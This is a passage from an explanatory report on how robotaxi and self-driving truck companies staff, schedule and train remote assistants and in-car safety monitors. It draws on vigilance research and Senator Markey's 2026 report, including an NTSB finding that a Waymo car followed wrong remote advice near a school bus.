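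Companies had a cheaper way to keep drivers engaged, which was to tell them what happened to the problems they reported. One driver felt satisfied when engineers fixed a problem he had reported, but another had reported the same fault at an intersection several times and concluded that nobody was listening. This feedback would also teach drivers which unusual events mattered, although it would not reveal the hazards they had missed.

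### Watching remotely and answering requests

A remote monitor who watches vehicles continuously has much the same vigilance problem as a safety driver, but has a narrower view and less ability to act. Most remote staff at the companies that answered Markey instead do what is usually called remote assistance. The vehicle keeps driving itself or stops safely, and sends a person a request for help when its software can't clearly interpret a situation.

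According to Waymo's letter, the car's software sends each request to an agent certified for that type of question. The agent might confirm what is blocking the road or suggest a path around it, and the software can use or reject the advice. The exchange typically lasts only seconds. The agent then returns to a common pool and does not watch a car or group of cars between requests.

Tesla's remote operators also work from a queue and cannot connect to cars at will. They can drive a car themselves as a last resort, but only if they take over at 2 mph or less and go no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Zoox is less clear about its staff's role, saying that they "monitor" the fleet but join in only when a vehicle sends a request.

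Because the car requests help, the remote assistant does not have to notice a rare signal unaided, which removes much of the vigilance problem. A drowsy assistant may answer late, but the car can wait or pull over. However, if the system misjudges a situation with high confidence, it will not send a request, and the assistant would never see a mistake that someone watching from the driving seat might catch.

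#### Staffing and workload

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Participants in the Coventry experiment did best with about five simulated cars, but they had to watch all of them continuously. Waymo's agents answer requests instead, so the number and length of the requests matter more than the number of cars.

Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. At this staffing ratio, agents who spent 30 seconds on each request would be busy all the time if the cars made a request every 2.8 miles, but only a tenth of the time if they made one every 28 miles.

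Outsiders can't tell how often remote staff intervene, because all seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An earlier letter from Markey's office cites a former Waymo operator who told Reuters in 2021 of intervening about 30 times a day, or once every 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and Waymo says requests per mile have since fallen considerably.

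#### Hours and training

The companies have disclosed more about the hours and training of remote staff than Tesla has about its in-car monitors.

| Company | Hours | Breaks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Classroom and driving instruction, simulated cases and an assessment |
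| Waymo | Shifts of about nine hours | Agents can log out when tired | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
| May Mobility | Just under seven hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Simulations, then supervised practice on private and public roads |
| Aurora, for trucks | 12-hour day or night shifts | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice and fatigue training |
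| Motional | Not stated | Not stated | About 60 days, including closed-course and supervised practice |

May Mobility's schedule comes closest to what vigilance research would suggest, even though its staff answer requests. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are harder to justify from that research. Waiting for requests could make people sleepy. On the Stuttgart test track, Figalová and colleagues found that people felt sleepier when they expected the car to alert them than when they drove. The participants were sitting in the car, so the result may not apply to someone at a desk with a steady supply of requests.

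#### Mistakes made when the car asks for help

A remote assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. In Lu's experiment, people's awareness of the surrounding cars kept improving for 7 to 12 seconds, and some exchanges between a car and a remote assistant may be shorter than that. A stationary car can usually wait, but Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which may discourage them from checking the scene again.

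Assistants may also approve a bad plan because the car proposed it. Motional's vehicles send a plan with the request, and May Mobility's staff can approve choices the vehicle suggests. Most of the Berlin students similarly accepted a wrong automated diagnosis. Practice with only correct proposals could make such approvals more likely.

At least one robotaxi has followed unsafe advice from a remote assistant, although companies say their cars will reject it. According to Markey's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence contributed, but offers no evidence for either.

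Senator Edward J. Markey's office probably puts too much weight on connection delays in general. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from the Philippines, where about half its agents work. The difference could matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but it matters much less when a person needs several seconds to understand a question. Markey plans to include limits on delay in a bill on remote assistance, along with rules on staff qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

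### How far companies apply the evidence

Having cars request help, instead of having people watch them constantly, is the clearest application of the research and follows Bainbridge's argument that an alarm has to do the monitoring when little happens. But its safety depends on how well the car recognises trouble. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, which strongly supports leaving its cars unwatched. Tesla's first million miles without monitors are far too few for a comparable result on serious crashes.

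Companies seem to have applied the evidence less consistently to people inside the car. The Chinese drivers' stints of an hour or less should limit fatigue, but almost no training could make up for the hours alleged in Houston. Tesla's passenger-seat monitors had to keep watch, which is the difficult part of the task, but could not respond by steering, which saved the Volvo drivers. Riders may have helped by keeping the monitors company, but they could also have distracted them.

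Training for remote staff uses practice better than it uses deliberately staged failures. Waymo replays recorded events, and May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations. Both methods prepare people for problems that someone has already noticed. In their letters, the companies do not mention exercises in which the vehicle confidently proposes something wrong. Failures of this kind made the Berlin students check later diagnoses more carefully.

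Companies can test vigilance much more safely at a remote station than on a public road. Trainers could add a simulated request containing a faulty plan to an agent's queue during an ordinary shift and record whether the agent spotted the fault. By repeating the test at different times of day and in the months after training, a company could measure how long the effects of training last.
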